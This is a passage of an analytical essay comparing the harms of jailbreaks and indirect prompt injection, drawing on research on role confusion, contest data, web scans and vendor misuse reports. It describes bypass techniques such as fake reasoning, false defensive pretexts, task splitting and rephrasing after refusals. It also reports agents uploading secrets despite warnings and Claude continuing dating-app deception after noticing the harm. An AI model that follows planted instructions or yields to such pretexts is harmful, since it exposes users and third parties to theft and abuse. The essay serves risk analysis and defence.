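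Another company's model may be a better alternative. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). An attacker would sensibly start with those two, but using either would still require a jailbreak. One vendor's safeguards therefore do little good while a comparable model lacks them, which is a reason to take jailbreaks of the less protected models more seriously.

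Open-weight models pose the hardest problem for the view. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computer. The developer then can't monitor its use, ban abusive users or withdraw it. Users can also remove its refusals. AISI met little resistance when it tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

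Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so people still have a reason to jailbreak closed models. Several organisations have measured the gap. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published an estimate for general ability in May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* page gives a newer one for cyber ability. AISI made separate estimates for short tasks and long attacks.

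| Estimate | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's 70 short tasks test particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. They range in difficulty from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. For the long attacks, AISI built simulated networks. In one, the model must complete 32 steps across roughly 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human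 expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that network as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing in a long task. The networks had no active defenders, so none of these results show how a model would fare against a well-guarded company. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models from January to September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again, since the two organisations use different tests.

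A lag of this size supports a limited version of the argument for putting jailbreaks first. A safeguard on a closed model protects the public from a particular ability for some months, until people can download a model with the same ability. But developers keep releasing better models, so at any moment some abilities are kept from the public only by safeguards. How much those safeguards matter depends on how much the best models improved during the lag.

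In spring 2026 they improved a lot. If open-weight models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would have matched April's Mythos Preview between August and November, but AISI warned that its results could not predict this. Moussouris expected many open-weight and foreign systems to match Fable and Mythos within months. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, and found it still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, it beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits.

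The value of a few months' delay depends on how defenders use it. AISI calls the gap preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. If he is right, four months may be too short for the hospital, but a universal jailbreak on the day of release would leave it no time to prepare.

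### Which abilities the objection covers

The objection holds for finding flaws in code that the user supplies, which is what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The objection also holds for turning a published software fix into an attack, because the fix shows where the flaw was and users stay exposed until they get the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to write working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, so a closed model that refused to do this would slow down few attackers.

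It fails, for now, for long attacks without human guidance and for the hardest exploits. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Anthropic and OpenAI hold back the abilities needed for these attacks and exploits, so a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or Astra could meaningfully help an attacker.

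We can't draw conclusions about biological and chemical weapons from the cyber estimates, and AISI says explicitly that nobody should extend its results to other capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable US models, but this doesn't show that its answers would be good enough to help anyone build a weapon. Epoch AI's general index doesn't test weapons knowledge either. Still, the four-month average is a reason to doubt that closed models will keep a long lead in biology, and defenders can't protect a population against a new pathogen the way they would patch a browser.

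As open-weight models improve, a jailbreak that unlocks a given ability becomes less important, because attackers can get that ability from an open-weight model instead. An indirect prompt injection that steals a given set of files does as much damage as before. A stranger who emails an accountant's AI assistant to steal her files can't get them from an open-weight model.

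## The case against a single ranking

There are also arguments against both rankings. One is that jailbreaks and indirect injections exploit the same weakness, so developers should fix it instead of ranking the attacks. Another is that the order depends on the system, because an attack that does little harm against a chatbot may be ruinous against an email assistant.

### Role confusion

Developers label the parts of a model's input and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models depend much less on the labels than on how the text is written. If a sentence in a web page reads like a user's request, the model tends to process it as one, even though the page is labelled as tool output. The researchers call this role confusion.

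The researchers tested the idea on text that models give even more weight than a user's request. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer and are trained to act on its conclusions. The researchers had another model write fake reasoning in the same style, concluding that a harmful request was allowed. They then put it in the user's message, where it should have had no more authority than anything else a user types.

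The researchers tested six OpenAI models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5) on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard jailbreak test. Without the fake reasoning, plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time. With the fake reasoning, more than 80 per cent of requests succeeded against o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17 and 52 per cent succeeded against the GPT-5 models.

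The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63 per cent for plausible ones. But rewriting the fake reasoning in ordinary language, while keeping its argument, cut average success from 61 per cent to 10 per cent. Replacing one common two-word phrase cut it by 19 percentage points. If success had depended on the argument, the rewriting should have made little difference.

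That fall comes from the jailbreak test alone, but the researchers also tried fake reasoning in an indirect injection. They asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a file of secret keys to an outside server. The command alone worked at most 2 per cent of the time, except against gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26 per cent. With fake reasoning added, the agent tried to send the file in 56 to 70 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

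The researchers put identical passages of neutral web text under each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's internal activity. Only the label varied, so the classifier could learn nothing about style. Yet when the researchers labelled real users' messages as tool output, the classifier still gave them an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent of being user text in the four open-weight models they examined.

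This measure also predicted which injections would work. The researchers planted the same command 1,000 times, varying only the wording around it. The agent's rate of obeying rose from 2 per cent when the command registered least like user text to 70 per cent when it registered most like it. The equivalent result for jailbreaks, a rise from 9 to 90 per cent, is weaker evidence. It pools the original fake reasoning with the rewritten versions, so it may partly repeat the earlier finding that the rewritten versions rarely work.

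The evidence for a shared weakness is good, but the paper covers only jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted part of the input. In a later account of the work, Ye and colleagues describe most other jailbreaks as "fundamentally persuasion", which can work even when the model correctly identifies the speaker as the user. The internal measurements come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

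By June 2026, according to the same account, the leading closed models mostly resisted fake reasoning. They seemed to do so by learning to discount text that resembles their own reasoning, rather than by learning to identify where the text came from. The researchers object that a model trained this way may also discount its real reasoning, and that attackers can look for a style of fake reasoning that still works.

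### When the attacks combine

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats injection and jailbreaking as successive stages of one attack. Injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input, which may be enough if the text asks for something the model would do for its user anyway. If the model has been trained to refuse the request, the text also needs a jailbreak.

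Ye and colleagues' agent experiment included both stages. In one run, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to upload secrets. It tried to upload them anyway after reading the fake reasoning.

Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, also needed both a jailbreak and an indirect prompt injection. It arrived as an email containing a role-play jailbreak. An email assistant that processed the message could leak private data, send spam and copy the malicious text into outgoing mail, where it could infect the next person's assistant. A count of attacks by type would have to include Morris II under both types.

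The two can also combine in the opposite order. In August 2026 Willison described research on the encrypted reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return to developers. The researchers gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company and jailbroke the weaker model into revealing it. They also got a model to reason about sending a file to an outside server, then passed that encrypted reasoning to another model, which became much more likely to send the file. The companies appear to have since blocked this method.

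An attack in August 2025 is harder to classify. Criminals put malicious code into Nx, a package that programmers use to build software. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the code looked for AI coding assistants on each victim's computer, switched off their permission checks and told them to search for files. The code gave these instructions as if it were the user, without the real user's knowledge, rather than placing them in a document for the assistant to fetch. kfchou's personal blog post *s1ngularity* reports that some assistants refused while many complied, but gives no figures. If that is right, training meant to stop users from misusing a model also protected some innocent users.

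Safeguards against misuse can also help an attacker. In June 2026 malware authors were adding forbidden text to their programs so that AI scanners would refuse to examine them. In JFrog's tests, described in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, a safeguard blocked the analysis in every Claude setup, and in Gemini when JFrog used it through Google's API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and identified the malware. The blocked models had also begun to identify it before the safeguard replaced their answers with a refusal. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, points out that conventional scanning methods still work, so the trick mainly threatens defenders who rely on a language model to sort files first. For those defenders, a stricter safeguard against jailbreaks makes planted text more effective.

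Combined attacks do occur, but it is hard to say how common they are. Brodt and colleagues list 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and record some form of jailbreaking for most of them, but they count overriding an application's own instructions as jailbreaking. Only two entries list a role-play jailbreak, and in one of those the attacker typed the prompt directly. The list therefore doesn't show that most indirect injections need a jailbreak.

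### Why a shared cause may need separate remedies

If a developer completely eliminated role confusion, a stranger's email to the accountant's assistant would have no authority, however much it sounded like her. This would stop most attempts by strangers to give the assistant orders, although an email could still mislead it with false information. It would help less against jailbreaks, because the jailbreaker really is the user, and the model would still have to decide whether to answer.

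Damianakis and Psounis (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *SoK*, a review of how attackers construct prompt injections. They rank the sources of a model's instructions by authority. The hard rules that a developer trains into the model come first, followed by instructions from the platform, the application and the user. Web pages and tool outputs have no authority. Jailbreaks attack the trained rules, while injections override the instructions ranked below them.

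Teaching a model to refuse more requests has the opposite limitation, since it helps against injections only when the planted request looks harmful. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which the harmful actions were close to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a planted message tells it to mark an important contract email as read and leave it out of the summary. Users routinely ask assistants to mark email as read, so a model has no general reason to refuse.

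An agent can also do well on a test for more than one reason. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that recognise a planted command and reject it from agents that ignore it because it is irrelevant to their task. Safety training strengthens the ability to reject commands, but it may not help an agent that was only ignoring irrelevant ones. An attacker can get past that agent by choosing a command that suits its task, as the contest organisers did.

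The shared weakness is a good reason to research how models represent the source of text, but it doesn't settle how to spend the rest of the budget. For example, removing an assistant's ability to send data out doesn't stop a user from asking for help with a weapon. Even OWASP, which groups the two attacks together, recommends separate remedies.

### How the order changes with the system

Brodt and colleagues argue that what an application can do limits how severe an attack on it can be. The most severe outcome they list is an attacker running any program on the victim's computer, which becomes possible when an agent can use a command line.

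The defences also differ. Zhang and colleagues argue that measures designed for systems that only take in and return text don't transfer cleanly to systems that fetch outside data and take actions. For example, a filter that checks a chatbot's answers for dangerous content would not flag the accountant's assistant forwarding a file.

| System | What a jailbreak could do | What planted text could do | More urgent attack |
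|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only assistant with an ordinary model | Produce offensive text, or information available elsewhere | Distort a summary of text that the user pastes in | Neither is very urgent |
| Email assistant | Write fraudulent messages, which other models can also write | Steal mail, hide messages or write to the user's contacts | Indirect injection |
| Coding agent | Help its user to write malicious code | Steal credentials, run the attacker's programs or add a hidden flaw to software | Usually indirect injection |
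| Frontier model with dangerous capabilities | Help its user to carry out an attack that they couldn't manage alone | Depends on the tools and data connected to it | Jailbreak, if the help is hard to get elsewhere |

The table describes what is possible but not how often it happens. Its rows also overlap. Claude Code can run on Fable 5, so Anthropic has to worry both about a user who jailbreaks it to attack a hospital and about a stranger who plants instructions in an honest programmer's files. For a product like that, knowing the type of system isn't enough to decide which risk ranks higher.

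### An expected-loss example with invented numbers

One way to compare a frequent small harm with a rare enormous one is by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability or average frequency in a year. All numbers in the basic example are invented.

Suppose an email assistant has 10,000 users, and each receives 50 messages a day from outside the organisation. That makes 500,000 messages a day, or 182.5 million a year. If one message in a million carries an attack, the assistant processes about 182 attacks a year. If 1 per cent of them succeed and each success costs $50,000, the expected loss is:

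182.5 million × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100 × $50,000 = $91,250 a year

The expected loss from injection, about $90,000 a year, comes from about 1.8 successful attacks a year. Suppose that a jailbreak of a frontier model could enable an attack that costs $10 billion. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is $1 million a year, about eleven times the loss from injection. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $10,000, and injection costs about nine times as much. The expected losses are equal when the chance is roughly 1 in 110,000.

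Nobody has measured that chance, and waiting won't reveal it soon. A hundred years without such an attack would be 99 per cent likely if the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000 and 99.99 per cent likely if it were 1 in a million, so a century without one would barely help distinguish the two. Researchers can test whether a model helps people with parts of an attack, but to turn the results into a yearly chance, they would also have to know how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many would find a jailbreak, and how many would fail for other reasons. The chance should include only attacks that wouldn't have happened without the jailbreak, which excludes attacks by anyone who could have used an open-weight model instead.

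The evidence for the injection side of the calculation is better, but not good enough to determine the total. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The invented 1 per cent falls within that range, so it is at least plausible, but the yearly loss in the example could be anywhere from about $46,000 to $776,000. Damianakis and Psounis found that about 2 per cent of the distinct entries in two other contests succeeded.

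Contest success rates may still be too high for ordinary email, because participants in Dziemian and colleagues' study could see the earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. The rates may also be too low, because the totals include failed practice attempts, while a criminal might practise in private and send only the version that worked.

The frequency of attacks is less certain. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. The scan covered web pages, not emails, and some of the injections may be harmless jokes. But if the same rate applied to the example, the yearly loss from injection would be $912,500, almost as much as the loss from jailbreaks at the higher chance.

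The result also depends on whose losses you count. If the company that sells the email assistant counts only its customers' losses, it will include the $91,250 and ignore the $10 billion, most of which would fall on people who have never used its product. A government has to count both, as well as the losses from every other email assistant. A thousand assistants of the same size would together account for $91 million in losses a year, while the $10 billion attack would still be a single event. The jailbreak would then need a yearly chance above about 1 in 110 to have the larger expected loss.

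Adding up the products in this way assumes that each injection is a separate event. That assumption might not hold for a worm like Morris II, which could pass from one assistant to the next, so that a single email might cause thousands of losses at once. Expected loss is also the same for a $10 billion loss once in 10,000 years as for a $1 million loss every year. A country could reasonably pay more to avoid the single disaster, especially if it would kill people.

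Even if everyone agreed on the expected losses, those figures alone wouldn't show where to spend the next dollar. At the higher chance of the jailbreak attack, jailbreaks have an expected loss of $1 million a year. Suppose $20,000 of work could either halve the injection losses of the original 10,000 users, saving about $46,000 a year, or cut the chance of the jailbreak attack by 1 per cent, saving $10,000 a year. The money should then go to injection first, although jailbreaks have the larger expected loss.

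## What harm direct jailbreaks have done

People have used language models to steal data, run deceptive dating apps and make sexual images of strangers, but many of them never had to get past a safeguard. A count of misuse therefore overstates the harm from jailbreaks unless it separates the cases that involved a jailbreak from those that didn't.

In a bypass, the user gets around a safeguard, for example by lying about the purpose of the work or splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. In plain compliance, the developer forbids the use and has safeguards, but they fail to catch the request and the model does the work. In other cases the model has no real safeguard against that use, either because the developer never built one or because somebody removed it from an open-weight model.

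Harm counts as jailbreak harm only if the user bypassed the model's safeguards to cause it. A plain request that the model answers doesn't count, even if it breaks the developer's rules, because making the safeguards harder to trick wouldn't have stopped it. The best evidence of a bypass is that the user overcame a refusal or needed a false pretext to get an answer. Using a VPN or a stolen account doesn't count either, because it defeats the company's controls on who may use the model, not on what the model will do.

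### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok was producing around 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives a reported total of 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 images were child sexual abuse material.

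The evidence suggests that users didn't need a jailbreak. The Decoder reports that simple text prompts were enough. An investigation by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that the companies had launched the image tool without proper safeguards, and that this allowed users to create and share the images.

Some evidence suggests that Grok did have safeguards. In early January, Grok blamed "lapses in safeguards" and said that xAI had safeguards but was still improving them, according to Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026). Reuters attributed these statements to Grok and not to anyone at xAI, and a chatbot's output is weak evidence of how its developer built it. Even if the statements were accurate, users don't have to trick a safeguard that fails against a simple request. X and xAI also disputed the Canadian findings. According to JURIST's *Canada privacy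 watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026), they argued that they had already removed illegal content and limited how people could use Grok, but that doesn't show that any safeguards restricted users at the start.

On 14 January, xAI announced that it had restricted image editing. Nine Reuters reporters then gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to Dagens' *Reuters finds Grok still creates sexualised images despite curbs*. The reporters repeatedly warned Grok that the people shown hadn't consented or would be distressed, whereas a jailbreaker would hide such reasons to refuse.

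The Grok images therefore resulted first from missing safeguards and then, after the January restrictions, from Grok simply complying with requests. Some users may also have tricked Grok, but they had little need to. The case is still relevant to jailbreaks because ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused similar requests from Reuters. Someone who wanted such images from those models would have had to bypass their safeguards, and the Grok case shows how much abuse can follow when users only have to ask.

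### An espionage campaign that needed a pretext

Jailbreaking played a part in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

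Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid such harmful work, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Both methods fit the definition of a bypass. They worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts and notified the organisations affected.

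The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and software passed Claude the tasks in between. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in through it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a stolen database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

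That estimate of who did the work doesn't show how much of the damage depended on Claude. The group was well funded and relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, so with more staff it might have attacked some of the same targets without Claude. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, which slowed the operators down because they had to check its results.

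Critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers or the fingerprints of its malware, which other companies can search for in their own records. Without them, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the Chinese attribution, the number of intrusions and the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Anthropic doesn't name the victims or estimate their losses. It also used the report to recommend AI for cyber defence, which it sells.

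The bypass is easier to believe than the scale, because Anthropic has little reason to invent a temporary failure of its own safeguards and the pretext was simple. But only a few intrusions are confirmed and there is no estimate of loss, so the harm can't be compared numerically with the cost of stolen email.

### Bypasses in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several cases include a clear bypass of safeguards, but the known results are modest.

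In one case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller pieces across later sessions. The resulting tools could log keystrokes, take screenshots and steal saved passwords, and they were aimed at people inside Iran. Anthropic says the developer used Claude to build and test these tools, not to run live attacks, and it reports no confirmed victims.

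Another case involved users linked to Chinese police and state security bodies. Claude refused a request for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. After the user rephrased the request, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", with measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. The ten may have suffered serious harm if officials acted on the guidance, but Anthropic does not say what happened to them.

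A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group got others through by hiding what the software was for and spreading the work over many sessions. It then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, since the group asked Claude within hours why it had. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service.

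An Istanbul-based company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. When Claude objected that one document was material for political defamation, the operator got around the objection by negotiating milder wording, then kept building the platform. Anthropic found no sign that the material had spread into real communities.

The largest jailbreaking campaigns in the report, by number of exchanges, harmed Anthropic. The company hides Claude's full reasoning from users because a rival could train its own model on it. One Chinese AI lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract the reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic says Alibaba used a fixed instruction to make Claude write its reasoning into its answers, and used the results to train its Qwen models.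 Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026.

Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so its account of the damage needs independent support. Anthropic argues that the public is also at risk because a model trained this way can acquire dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. That is plausible, but the report doesn't trace an attack on anyone else to a copied model.

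### Large thefts with no bypass described

The most damaging thefts in the September report come with no explanation of how the attackers got Claude to help.

| Attacker, as Anthropic describes it | Targets | Reported theft |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
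| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Companies in several industries, including an airline and an energy company | More than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| GTG-50029, one French-speaking activist | 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers | An estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes, including about 140,000 records from a campaign platform that revealed political opinions |

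All three attackers used Claude extensively. In one of the ShinyHunters thefts, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting data from about 200 customers of a software company. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets and built a searchable website for exposing people affiliated with a political movement.

The attackers may have used a pretext like that of GTG-1002, or Claude may have complied without one, since searching a database or testing a password is ordinary work for a system administrator. Some of the attackers ran Claude on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to the model. The stolen keys made them look like legitimate customers but don't explain why Claude complied. Because it's unclear whether these attacks involved jailbreaks, their losses can't be included in a total for jailbreaks or used as evidence that jailbreaks are rare.

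In other cases, the report gives enough detail to show that Claude simply complied. Two Iranian security units used Claude to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times utility that collected users' identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many requests for the software itself.

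A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some with people who had disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. The studio didn't need a jailbreak, so a model with better resistance to jailbreaks would have done the same.

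Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos models. So Anthropic hasn't reported a criminal unlocking a frontier model's full hacking abilities, the attack that most worries people who consider jailbreaks the greater risk. But Fable 5 had been on sale only since June, and was off the market for more than two weeks of that time. Attackers may also have preferred older models with weaker safeguards, which were clearly capable enough for large thefts.

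### Biology

One worry is that a jailbroken model could help an untrained person make a pathogen. In February 2026, Hong and co-authors published a randomised trial testing whether models give novices useful help in the laboratory. Of the 153 participants, some used language models from mid-2025 and others had the internet only. On the main endpoint, 5.2 per cent succeeded with the models and 6.6 per cent with the internet only.

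The trial found no benefit from the models, but it was too small to rule one out. If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent four and five people. With so few successes, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points lower with the models to 7 points higher. At the upper end, the models would have doubled the success rate. The trial also tested novices, so it didn't measure how much a model would help a trained biologist.

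The result is dated because the models have changed since. In its September report, Anthropic says that tests clearly placed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models. That doesn't show that the new models are dangerous, and only a new trial could measure how much they help novices. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026.

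The same report describes five biological cases, which Anthropic believes are the first any private company has made public. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they meant harm. In all five cases, the scientists either were in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude or reached it through covert channels, but getting past a regional block isn't a jailbreak.

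The safeguards worked in the two most worrying cases, at least on the stronger models. In one, a classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform that sent the request then began sending a competitor's more permissive model the prompts that Claude would refuse. Claude later helped edit research documents from the same project, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. That wording may have got the work past the classifier, though Anthropic doesn't say so. In the other case, a researcher planning to adapt bird flu to mammals could use only Anthropic's weakest models. The company judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

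Claude gave more help in the remaining cases, and Anthropic describes no bypass in them. Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed the work because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, but the people on these projects were experts working on new molecules that could become medicines or poisons.

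No case in the report links a jailbreak to an illness or the release of a biological agent. The evidence on biological harm therefore consists of one small trial with older models and a few projects whose outcomes no outsider knows.

### What vendors can't see

A vendor can study only the conversations on its own systems. Anthropic's cases therefore cover only misuse of Claude, and even then they are incomplete when an operation uses several models. The dating-app studio used other companies' models for images and suggested replies, and the virologists' platform sent its most sensitive questions elsewhere.

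Vendors also choose what to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report aren't typical, but are the most notable and novel that it found. They show what attackers can do, but can't be used to estimate how often attackers succeed, which would require the number of attempts, refusals and bypasses. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of these accounts had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The study counted banned accounts, so it doesn't measure how many jailbreaks took place.

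Misuse that involves many requests is probably easier to detect. GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests, at times several a second, and that persistence led to its detection. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot, gets one dangerous answer and stops creates no such pattern. Combining several vendors' records wouldn't be simple either because, as Anthropic acknowledges, developers have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

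How people use an answer afterwards is the hardest thing to trace. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then has to rely on public reporting and data from other platforms. The group in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline, so banning its accounts didn't end its research. If someone used a jailbroken answer in a crime a year later, the vendor would have at most an old conversation, and the police might have no reason to ask for it.

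## What harm indirect prompt injection has done

Researchers have made AI assistants leak private email, and they have found web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents to send money or delete files. Very few of their reports identify a victim. People can easily overstate the harm from this attack if they count successful tests, or pages whose instructions no agent followed, as actual losses.

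The evidence has four levels. A demonstration shows that an attack can work, usually against the researcher's own account. A planted attack is text that someone has put where a stranger's AI system might read it. The text can sit on a web page for years before any agent reads it, and the agent may not follow it. In a confirmed compromise, a real system followed planted instructions and the attacker gained something. A measured loss is a confirmed compromise with a figure for the damage, such as the amount of money stolen or the number of records copied.

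### Demonstrations that sound like attacks

Many of the best-known cases, including EchoLeak, are demonstrations, although headlines can obscure this. The security company Forcepoint published Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* in August 2026, but Gibney had attacked only a laboratory email summariser that he had deliberately left without defences.

A demonstration against ChatGPT came closer to real conditions. ChatGPT runs code in containers, and containers from different accounts can't contact each other directly. But researchers at the security company Check Point found that all the containers could reach the same internal store of software packages and leave notes there, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. An attacker could leave instructions in the store, then send the victim a prompt or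 shared conversation that got the victim's agent to look for them. In the test, the agent collected email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it in the store for the attacker, while giving the victim an ordinary answer. OpenAI has since closed this route, and the test doesn't show that any attacker used it.

### What the web scans found

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, which produced many false alarms because articles about the subject quote the same phrases. They then had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious passage and checked the results by hand.

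Most of what they found was mild. Some site owners had hidden jokes that changed an assistant's tone, and others had asked for extra context in AI summaries or tried to keep AI agents away. Some businesses had told assistants to recommend them over their competitors, as a tent manufacturer did in an example Willison imagined in 2023. A few passages were meant to steal data, and several sites carried commands to delete files on a user's computer. Google thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work, and it saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

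Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive varies in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. If the archive grew from 2 billion pages one month to 3 billion in another, the count would rise by about 50 per cent even if injections were no more common.

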